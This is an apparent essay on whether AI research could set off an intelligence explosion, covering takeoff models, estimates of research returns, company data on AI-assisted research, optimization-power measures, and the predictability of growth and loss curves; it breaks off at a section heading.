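In his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky stressed that human brains have stayed much the same while they improved everything else, including computer chips. A self-improving AI would change the designer too, so he concluded that the loop should either peter out quickly or run away. A smooth path in between would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right shape.

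*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI researchers take over the work of doubling computer speeds and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and the total never exceeds four years. Hans Moravec later noticed that the total time can be finite even if speeds don't double with each generation. It is finite if the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast. Neither version of the model includes the fact that each doubling of chip speeds has required more labour and capital than the one before.

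In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the key issue is the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking becomes possible when a mind uses its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. One of his main pieces of evidence was human evolution. Hominid brains grew severalfold in a few million years under natural selection, which can't plan ahead, and he saw no sign that the returns to better brains had fallen steeply. This is some evidence about brains, but evolution didn't use the improved brains to design the next ones, so it tells us little about how strong the feedback would be when an AI improves itself.

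Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky when they debated takeoff on a shared blog in 2008. He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to build tools for improving its own tools until it can outcompete whole industries. Few investors would believe such a plan could work. Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of the computer mouse and hypertext, had pursued a similar plan in the 1960s. His tools spread and made people more productive, but his own team didn't pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

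Hanson also thought that intelligence consists mostly of many separate pieces of know-how, so improvement would come from many teams copying and trading with one another. He estimated that the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every thousand years or so under farming, and every 15 years under industry, and that a similar jump could cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But he doubted that one project could do this alone while everyone else made no progress. He also objected that Yudkowsky was reasoning from abstractions, such as "recursion", that nobody had tested against data on past growth.

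Yudkowsky's argument has a gap, whether or not Hanson's economics is right. Any departure from an exponent of exactly 1 does eventually change the kind of growth, but if the exponent is only slightly above or below 1, the change can take a very long time to become visible.

### Research that makes its own researchers

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, and several economists use a model adapted from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of innovation. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that doubling *A* halves the computing needed for a given result. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

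growth rate of *A* = *L*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*),

in suitable units. The exponent *a* is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* is above 0 because the easiest ideas go first.

With human researchers, *L* is a separate input, and progress slows unless the workforce keeps growing. Once AI does the research, *L* depends on *A*. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* gives

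growth rate of *A* = *A*^(*a*−*b*).

Progress accelerates if *a* is larger than *b*, or in other words if *r* = *a*/*b* is above 1. The ratio *r* measures the returns to research effort, the number of times that efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + *a* − *b* instead, but both versions of *r* cross 1 at the same point.)

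If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, then *r* = 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes 93% as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 11.2 and the third 10.4. The infinite series of doublings takes 1/(1 − 0.933) ≈ 15 times as long as the first, so the equation diverges after about 15 years.

Hardly anyone watching the first few years would call this an explosion. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 7.5 years, and by then efficiency is doubling only twice as fast as at the start. With *a* = 0.5, growth would be exponential and the same gain would take ten years. With *a* = 0.4, progress would keep slowing and the gain would take about 14 years. For years, a change in funding could easily hide the differences between the three curves, although one leads to infinity and another to ever longer doubling times.

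*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. It can exceed 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be very rapid while it is still below 1 if something else, such as money, is driving that progress.

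An equation that reaches infinity is also a poor guide to how an explosion would end. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the cycle of designing, training and testing a new model is unlikely to shrink toward zero time. In the path it considers most likely, growth starts out exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates while AI shortens each cycle, settles into a faster exponential when the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. The essay therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their cycles take. It also points out that *A* measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. An unlimited supply of equally able researchers might not solve every problem that a more intelligent one could.

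### What the evidence says about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing *a* or *b*. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, then *L*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*) has been constant, which requires *a* times the growth rate of *L* to equal *b* times the growth rate of *A*. It follows that

*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes both growth rates from earlier studies. By one estimate, the efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, triples every year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year too. Efficiency and effort therefore grow at about the same rate, so *r* is about 1.

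That estimate depends on which study one believes, and the evidence doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training, which would make *r* about 2.1 (ln 10/ln 3). Another estimate on their list has efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and 1.5-fold at small ones, which would give 0.8 and 0.4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

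The denominator of *r*, the growth rate of research effort, is changing as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI labour was already a large part of research effort, total effort has lately grown much faster than threefold a year. Unless efficiency growth sped up just as much, a new estimate of *r* would then be lower.

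### Experiments, chips and easy apples

The model assumes that more AI labour is enough to speed up research. But AI researchers test ideas by training AI models, which takes chips. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. If an AI company had a million automated researchers but no more chips, many of the researchers might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

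If research effort is the geometric mean of labour and experimental compute, and compute is fixed, doubling labour raises effort by only 41%. This halves *a* from 0.6 to 0.3 and lowers *r* from 1.2 to 0.6, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last instead of 7% less time. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and the chips are already fully used, extra labour adds nothing.

But better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If doubling *A* halves the compute that a useful experiment takes, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many, which cancels the loss. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a constant size. If they have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the latest models, their experiments must grow as the models do. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental compute from how companies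 respond to changes in their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could measure this by randomly varying how much labour and compute its teams get or, much more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Training compute may be a separate limit. A 2025 study by Gundlach and others found that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With *T* fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*, and further improvements have no effect. They also caution against reading too much into the finding, because companies have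 been buying ever more chips and so had much more reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale than for any others.

AI may also speed up only some of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cutting the cheaper process's cost to zero would only lower the total to 1. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, because many researchers say that agents are so far taking only the low-hanging fruit.

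None of these limits is certain to constrain progress, and some may loosen. More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys chips and data. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model, acceleration can occur even if the research loop is too weak to cause it alone, though they expect the economic loop to be slower.

### Fifteen percent a point

So far the model has assumed that AI does all the research. To ask whether today's partial automation is enough, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers:

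*r* × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency).

Progress in efficiency sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1, with no growth in staff or chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. From earlier data, they estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 (one natural-log unit) raises the index by about 6.5 points. With *r* = 1, each one-point gain must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. So Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

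Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises research effort 1.8-fold. With *r* = 1, that supports only another 1.8-fold gain in efficiency, so each round is weaker than the one before and the loop fades.

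This is a very rough calculation. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't quite match the 16 points. Averaging over 16 points can also obscure a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI systems, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

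The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he writes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only 1.8. Most of that difference could come from how much one discounts engineers' reports of their own productivity gains. If the other numbers stay the same, a factor of five to ten corresponds to productivity multiplying by 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, instead of by four. Such a discount isn't unreasonable, since technical workers elsewhere reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey, and an earlier METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

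### Two public records of the same years

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress over time. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 197 days for data since 2019, 131 for data since 2023, and 89 for data since 2024.

These doubling times come from three overlapping periods that all end at the same date, not from successive doublings, so their decline need not mean that growth is hyperbolic. A single change of pace would be enough to explain it. If the horizon had doubled about every seven months until 2024 and every three months since then, the figures would fall in the same way, because each later starting date leaves out more of the slow years. The doubling time also did not keep shrinking in later estimates. Anthropic's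 *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

The newest part of the record is the least reliable. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the strongest models had reached by spring 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that even an infinite horizon would show only that a system never fails at the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be poor at learning from few examples, or at work that the test leaves out.

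On Epoch's index, the best scores over the same years look like a straight line. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and since then it has climbed about 15 points a year.

The two records are consistent, because when a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises by equal steps. A horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles about four times a year, so at 15 points a year each doubling corresponds to a little under 4 points. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index. On that scale, one point multiplies capability by 2.7, and a year's 15 points multiply it by more than three million. This doesn't mean that a machine becomes three million times as clever. The choice of scale doesn't affect their condition, because a scale that increases the gain in capability per unit of efficiency reduces the gain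 in research effort per unit of capability by the same factor.

The index can rise in a straight line without a feedback loop. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and training compute has grown four- to fivefold. If both count equally, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the index should rise by 6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5), or about 17 points a year. That is close to the observed slope, but the match isn't an independent test because the 6.5 comes from the same index. More than half of the rise would come from buying chips. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the index would rise only about 7 points a year.

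### Figures from inside the companies

AI companies would probably be the first to notice if AI had begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In September 2026 it published a chart of the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. Based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. OpenAI published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI. Willison (2026) describes spending that stays near zero in February, reaches about $150 in June and then climbs steeply to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that the jump began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

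These steep curves show how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they progress as a result. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to reading Anthropic's chart as a step toward an intelligence explosion. He argues that delegating tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress and improving recursively are different things, and that each can happen without the next. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are much better off. Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck because they do the work in between that is too hard to specify as a task. On the chart, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero.

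Naam reads the figures similarly. He argues that heavy AI use brings sharply diminishing returns, that OpenAI's data show a weak feedback loop, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. As of September 2026, he saw no sign of acceleration.

The best evidence against that last claim appeared six weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR see internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interview its staff over 11 weeks. The central result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of Epoch's index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause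 this, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

If the industry-wide figures above applied to Anthropic and training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, efficiency would have to grow about thirtyfold a year, instead of threefold, for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast. Such a large speed-up would be hard to reconcile with the idea that AI assistance makes no difference to results.

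Epoch's public index shows nothing similar. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year. METR counted models that the public can't use, which may explain part of the difference. A single company can also improve faster than the frontier for a while by catching up with it.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but says that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research,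 says it is hard to tell by how much, and promises a report with the company's own analysis.

Forecasters disagree about what to expect next. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

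The "if" in Cotra's extrapolation matters a great deal. If AI had doubled the speed of research only once, the trend would be steeper but still straight, and the record up to October 2026 would look the same as if the speed were about to double again. The reported rise from 6-fold to 12-fold productivity suggests continuing change, but it may not be enough for a self-sustaining loop. At 15% a point, a doubling of productivity meets the condition of Cunningham and colleagues only if the newer model is at most 4.5 points better. If Anthropic's index was rising at 1.9 times Epoch's 15 points a year, it would gain 4.5 points in under two months, but the newer model came a few months after the older one. These figures put the loop close to the threshold but probably below it, though they are too rough to support much confidence either way.

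### Why the record is not in bits

Measuring optimization in bits requires a state space, an ordering and a baseline distribution. The public series have orderings, since longer horizons and higher scores are better, but they have no baseline distributions. Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, and Epoch's index scores models by their performance on tests of differing difficulty. Neither measures the probability that something at least as good would have arisen without the optimization. Spending per researcher and the share of work that Claude leads are even further from a count of bits, because they measure effort, which is closer to what Bostrom meant by optimization power.

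In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. This contest comes closer to measuring optimization power because its results have a clear ordering.

Benthall also objected in 2014 that Yudkowsky's measure can't help identify the pace of AI development, because it only describes how to infer an optimizer from an improbable result. The speedrun is a good test of that objection.

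The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each one-percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimized version, and they made only small contributions. Expressing the 33-fold gain in bits would require knowing how often a program written without this effort would train at least as fast. That frequency depends on whether the baseline is random text, random edits to the original program, or the work of an average programmer, and the choice could change the result by thousands of bits.

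Last year's model could serve as the baseline. If it completes a task once in a thousand attempts and this year's model always completes it, the success counts as about 10 bits. But confirming a 20-bit gain would take millions of attempts by the old model, and the score can't rise once the new model always succeeds. The measure would run out of range, as METR's tasks have.

Bits measured against a fixed baseline have a rate in principle, but Benthall was right in practice, because nobody has a baseline that stays useful over years of AI progress. He also noted that discussions of optimization power left out computational complexity, the theory of how much computing a problem requires. Measuring in bits omits complexity by design, but a takeoff model depends on it because *b* summarizes how quickly the search for better algorithms gets harder.

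An idealized case shows how the two could fit together. Suppose research consists of drawing ideas at random and keeping the best, with a single draw as the baseline. Each doubling of the total number of draws then adds about one bit. Suppose also that the efficiencies of ideas have a power-law tail, with each doubling of draws multiplying the best efficiency by 2^*r*. If AI does the drawing, at a speed proportional to its efficiency, then *r* = 1 gives a constant number of bits per year and a straight optimization curve. This rate doubles with every five bits gained if *r* = 1.2, and halves if *r* = 0.8. To plot the real curve, we would need to know how the efficiencies of undiscovered algorithms are distributed.

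## Whether an optimization curve can be predicted

Nobody knows the distribution of efficiencies among undiscovered algorithms, so nobody can calculate the optimization curve of AI research in advance. A forecaster can still try easier predictions, such as where a system will end up, which states it will pass through on the way, or just the shape of its curve. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others.

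In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky argues that we can often predict a strong optimizer's result without being able to predict its steps. On a ride to the airport, for example, a closed bridge makes the route harder to predict but hardly changes the prediction that the driver will get there. However, predicting the result gives only the curve's eventual height. A straight line, an exponential and a sudden jump can all reach the same height, and they can reach it at different times.

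The shape of an optimization curve can be predictable even when the search's path is not. Nobody can predict which states random search will find, but its definition implies that the *N*th draw adds about 1.44/*N* bits on average.

### Growth that follows from a system's structure

In his *Draft*, Altair says he suspects his framework of states, orderings and baselines has theorems that identify exactly which systems tend to show exponential optimization power. He doesn't state one, and it is unclear whether anyone has proved one since. The closest results are theorems about the exponential growth of quantities.

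The simplest concern positive linear systems. Suppose each unit of molecule X makes one unit of molecule Y per hour, each unit of Y makes four units of X per hour, and neither gets used up. Then

d*x*/d*t* = 4*y* and d*y*/d*t* = *x*.

A mixture that grows at a rate λ without changing its proportions must satisfy λ*x* = 4*y* and λ*y* = *x*, so λ² = 4. The solution λ = 2 requires twice as much X as Y. The other solution, λ = −2, would require a negative amount of one molecule. Mathematicians call these rates eigenvalues, and the largest is the dominant eigenvalue. Starting with one unit of X and no Y, the amounts are

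*x* = (e^(2*t*) + e^(−2*t*))/2 and *y* = (e^(2*t*) − e^(−2*t*))/4.

The terms in e^(−2*t*) soon become negligible, leaving growth at the dominant eigenvalue. The total amount grows at a rate of 1 per hour at first, whereas a system that starts with one unit of Y and no X grows at a rate of 4. After one hour the two rates are 1.98 and 2.02. Extrapolating from the first few minutes would give a badly wrong answer in either case. Anyone who knew the two production rates could calculate the long-run rate without observing the system.

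The Perron–Frobenius theorem extends this to any number of components. If no component directly reduces another, and each contributes at least indirectly to every other, all starting mixtures approach the same proportions and a growth rate equal to the dominant eigenvalue. If the components also break down, that eigenvalue may be negative, and the system then shrinks exponentially.

The total mass of a cell or an ecosystem often grows exponentially, even though enzymes saturate and species compete, which makes the underlying dynamics nonlinear. *Origin of exponential growth in nonlinear reaction networks* (Lin, Kussell and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions that explain this. The main condition is scalability, which means that doubling the amount of every component doubles the rate of every reaction. The rates must also vary smoothly, and a reaction must stop when one of its ingredients runs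 out. Under these conditions, the proportions of the components change in the same way whether the system is large or small, and they alone determine its percentage growth rate at each moment.

The other condition is ergodicity, meaning that an average over a long run equals an average over the system's possible states, weighted by how often it visits them. Together these conditions guarantee a definite long-run growth rate, which may be positive, zero or negative. The proportions don't have to settle. Lin and colleagues simulated a network of two coupled genetic oscillators whose proportions varied chaotically, and its average growth rate still converged.

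Whether cooperating molecules grow hyperbolically also depends on scalability. In a droplet of fixed size, doubling the number of molecules quadruples the number of encounters, so the reaction isn't scalable and can give hyperbolic growth. In a cell whose volume grows with its contents, doubling everything leaves the concentrations unchanged and only doubles the encounters, so the same reaction can give exponential growth.

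The theory assumes an environment that supplies unlimited materials. Even then, some networks linger near one composition after another for longer and longer periods, so their average growth rate never settles. Lin and colleagues also prove that a scalable network can't have a positive long-run growth rate without an autocatalytic circuit, a set of reactions that together make everything they depend on. They don't prove that such a circuit is sufficient for growth, although they call it sufficient in their discussion. For example, a molecule that copies itself once an hour on average but breaks down twice as fast forms such a circuit and still dies out.

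None of this amounts to Altair's theorem, because converting growth in a quantity into growth in bits requires a baseline. Suppose we rank states by total mass, and mass grows exponentially. Optimization power is then constant on a 1/*x* baseline and grows exponentially on a baseline with an exponential tail. One could call the second result a small theorem of the kind Altair wants, but it depends as much on the choice of baseline as on the growth. And if we rank only the proportions of the components, and use the network's own long-run distribution of proportions as the baseline, the average gain is zero however fast the network grows. A full theorem would need to specify which baselines it covers and justify using them.

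### What no general method can do

Some negative results limit how far such theorems could go. The most famous are the "no free lunch" theorems, which Wolpert and Macready proved for search algorithms in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They assume a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores, and they measure an algorithm's progress by the number of different candidates it has tried. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, all algorithms perform identically.

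With three candidates, each either good or bad, there are eight possible problems. The first candidate an algorithm tries is good in four of them, at least one of its first two is good in six, and at least one of all three is good in seven. The average success curve is therefore 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, however the algorithm chooses its next candidate. On this kind of average, an algorithm that always climbs is no better at finding peaks than one that always descends. A second theorem gives a similar result for problems that change during the search, averaged over all the ways they could change.

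When every assignment of scores is weighted equally, the scores an algorithm has already sampled carry no information about the rest. Wolpert and Macready also consider a fixed problem and average over algorithms instead. They conclude that an algorithm's behaviour on a problem so far gives no a priori justification for predicting its future behaviour on that problem.

These theorems are correct, but almost all the problems in the average are patternless. With a thousand candidates and two possible scores, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ problems, and fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than a full list of its scores. Real problems usually have more structure. In a valley, for instance, neighbouring points have similar heights. Wolpert and Macready themselves attribute the success of practical algorithms to how well the algorithms match the problems people give them. The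 theorems don't cover performance by clock time. They do rule out deriving a curve from the algorithm without any assumption about the problem. The calculation that a ball in a round bowl has constant power is consistent with this, because it used the shape of the bowl.

The physicist Cristopher Moore proved a different kind of limit in 1990. He showed that a particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional force field can carry out any computation, with the endless digits of its position serving as memory. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can determine, for every computation, whether it will ever finish. So no general method can determine whether such a particle will ever enter a given region, even when its exact starting position is known. If that region ranks first and everywhere else ties for last, the optimization curve stays flat until the particle arrives, and no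 general method can determine whether the curve will ever jump.

Moore's result concerns unlimited time and perfect precision. Simulating a thousand steps is enough to find out whether the particle arrives within a thousand steps. Any noise would scramble the distant digits that store the memory. Many individual systems, such as a ball in a valley, are also still easy to predict. The result rules out a complete theory of optimization curves, but it gives little reason to doubt any particular forecast.

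### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists have tested a forecast of this kind over tens of thousands of generations. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, which have lived in the same laboratory environment ever since. His team regularly freezes samples and can later revive them to compete with their descendants, which shows how much fitter the descendants have become.

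A single population improves in steps, as one beneficial mutation after another spreads through it. The average fitness of all twelve populations rises much more smoothly and gradually slows. Two simple curves, each with two adjustable numbers, describe this average well. One levels off at a maximum fitness. The other is a power law, under which fitness eventually rises by about the same percentage each time the number of generations doubles, so growth keeps slowing but never stops. The two curves are hard to tell apart by eye, and in slides for a talk, Lenski gives their correlations with average fitness as 0.969 and 0.981.

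The two curves differed more clearly when extrapolated. The researchers fitted both to only the first 20,000 generations and compared the predictions with data up to generation 50,000. The power law predicted later fitness well, while the curve with a maximum underestimated it. The experiment's website, The LTEE, plots this comparison. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, concluded that fitness appears to increase without bound. Over 1,100 further competitions then extended the record by 10,000 generations, and the power law again did better.

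The forecast's success is impressive, but it doesn't show why the forecast worked. Wiser and colleagues derived the power law from a model in which beneficial mutations compete with one another and each helps less as fitness rises. However, *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between rival models, including some in which mutations don't directly affect one another's benefits. Models that make the same predictions for the next 10,000 generations might make different predictions about what would happen if someone changed the food or the mutation rate.

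### Loss curves that share one shape

Altair gives loss curves in machine learning as an example of his optimization curves, although they measure error and have no baseline distribution. Researchers have found that loss often falls as a power of the model's size and of the amount of training data. These regularities are called scaling laws. In suitable units, one common form is

loss = *L*₀ + *t*^(−μ) + *p*^(−ν),

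where *t* is the amount of data, *p* is the number of adjustable numbers (parameters) in the model, μ and ν are positive constants, and *L*₀ is a floor that no amount of training gets below.

In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that this regularity extends to the whole curve. They subtracted the floor from each model's loss, divided by the final value, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The resulting curves were almost the same for models of different sizes.

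The formula explains part of this. The most efficient training length keeps the data term and the size term in a fixed ratio *r* at the end of training. A fraction *x* of the way through, the loss above the floor is therefore

(*rx*^(−μ) + 1)/(*r* + 1)

times its final value. The size of the model has dropped out. If *r* = 1 and μ = 0.5, for example, every model has 1.5 times its final excess loss when it is a quarter of the way through.

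Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model as training proceeds, which bends the curve away from this formula. The curves still matched, and for much of training they matched more closely than curves from repeated runs of one model with different random seeds. But the match depended on good settings. In a test on chess games, the curves stopped matching when the amount of data grew as the 1.2 power of model size instead of the 1.02 power that Qiu and colleagues had estimated to be best. Their language-style models had only about 10 million to 80 million parameters, and they describe the experiments as small-scale.

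Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. To get it, they had to give models of every size the same schedule for shrinking the optimizer's updates, the same amount of data per parameter, and the same share of training over which the optimizer effectively averages its updates.

The shared curve helped the team find a fault in one run of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The loss visibly rose only after 90% of training, but comparison with a smaller model's curve showed that the trouble had begun at around 60%, when the job had restarted on a different allocation of computers. This led the team to a numerical error in the code. They also used the shared curve to choose between settings for large models after 10% to 30% of training. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point worked at first for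 a 3.3-billion-parameter model but failed for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, set a harder test with 682 public training runs from many sources. Forecasters saw the first 20% of each run and had to predict the rest. Repeating the last observed value scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1. On smooth loss curves, the best general-purpose curve-fitting method scored 0.62, and the best language model, which could also read the run's settings and code, scored 0.66. A score of 0.66 means an error about a third as large as the error from repeating the last value. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, the scores fell to 0.13 and 0.43, respectively.

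Information from outside the curve greatly improved predictions. Showing one language model the full curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%. Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small models, some with a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of the run. The two strongest language models read a description of the change and picked the run that would finish with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was already ahead was right 46% of the time. One of the models predicted that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116. Extrapolation could not have predicted this, because the change had not yet affected the early curves.

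The same researchers tried to forecast the progress of AI agents working on research tasks. An agent's best score so far rises in steps separated by long flat stretches. On single runs, no forecaster did better than repeating the last value. The median final score of many runs on one task was more predictable. Forecasts of it scored about 0.33, though a simple statistical method did as well as the language models. The bacteria show a similar contrast between the steps in a single population and the smooth average of twelve.

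### Learning curves that misbehave

All of these forecasts rely on curves keeping a regular shape, and many curves don't. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves from 28 learning methods and 265 datasets, mostly tables of the kind businesses keep. These curves plot a method's error against the number of training examples, not time. People often assume that more data never makes a method worse and that each additional example helps less than the one before.

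About 14% of the curves clearly violated these assumptions, almost twice the previous estimate. The researchers compared all pairs of training-set sizes and counted a violation only when it passed a strict statistical test, so the true share may well be higher. Some curves rose to a peak before falling again, some got worse and never recovered, and some improved suddenly.

The share of ill-behaved curves depended strongly on the method. It was 1.5% for decision trees, 28% for a simple neural network and 46% for quadratic discriminant analysis, an older statistical technique. So on real datasets, knowing the algorithm helps predict the shape of its curve, even though it would not help in the no-free-lunch average. Rescaling the input data rarely made the curves well-behaved. Standard formulas fitted the ill-behaved curves worse, because most of these formulas can only fall and flatten out.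 Curves for different methods also crossed, so a procedure that drops the weakest methods early sometimes drops the one that would have ended up best.

Even an accurate forecast of loss may not predict what a model will be able to do. This is a serious limitation, because people usually forecast loss as a means of forecasting abilities. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer to a multiple-choice question rises from 0.30 to 0.40, which lowers its loss. If its probability for one wrong answer rises from 0.25 to 0.45 at the same time, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on specific tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could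 completely change the scaling pattern.

### Warning signs before a jump

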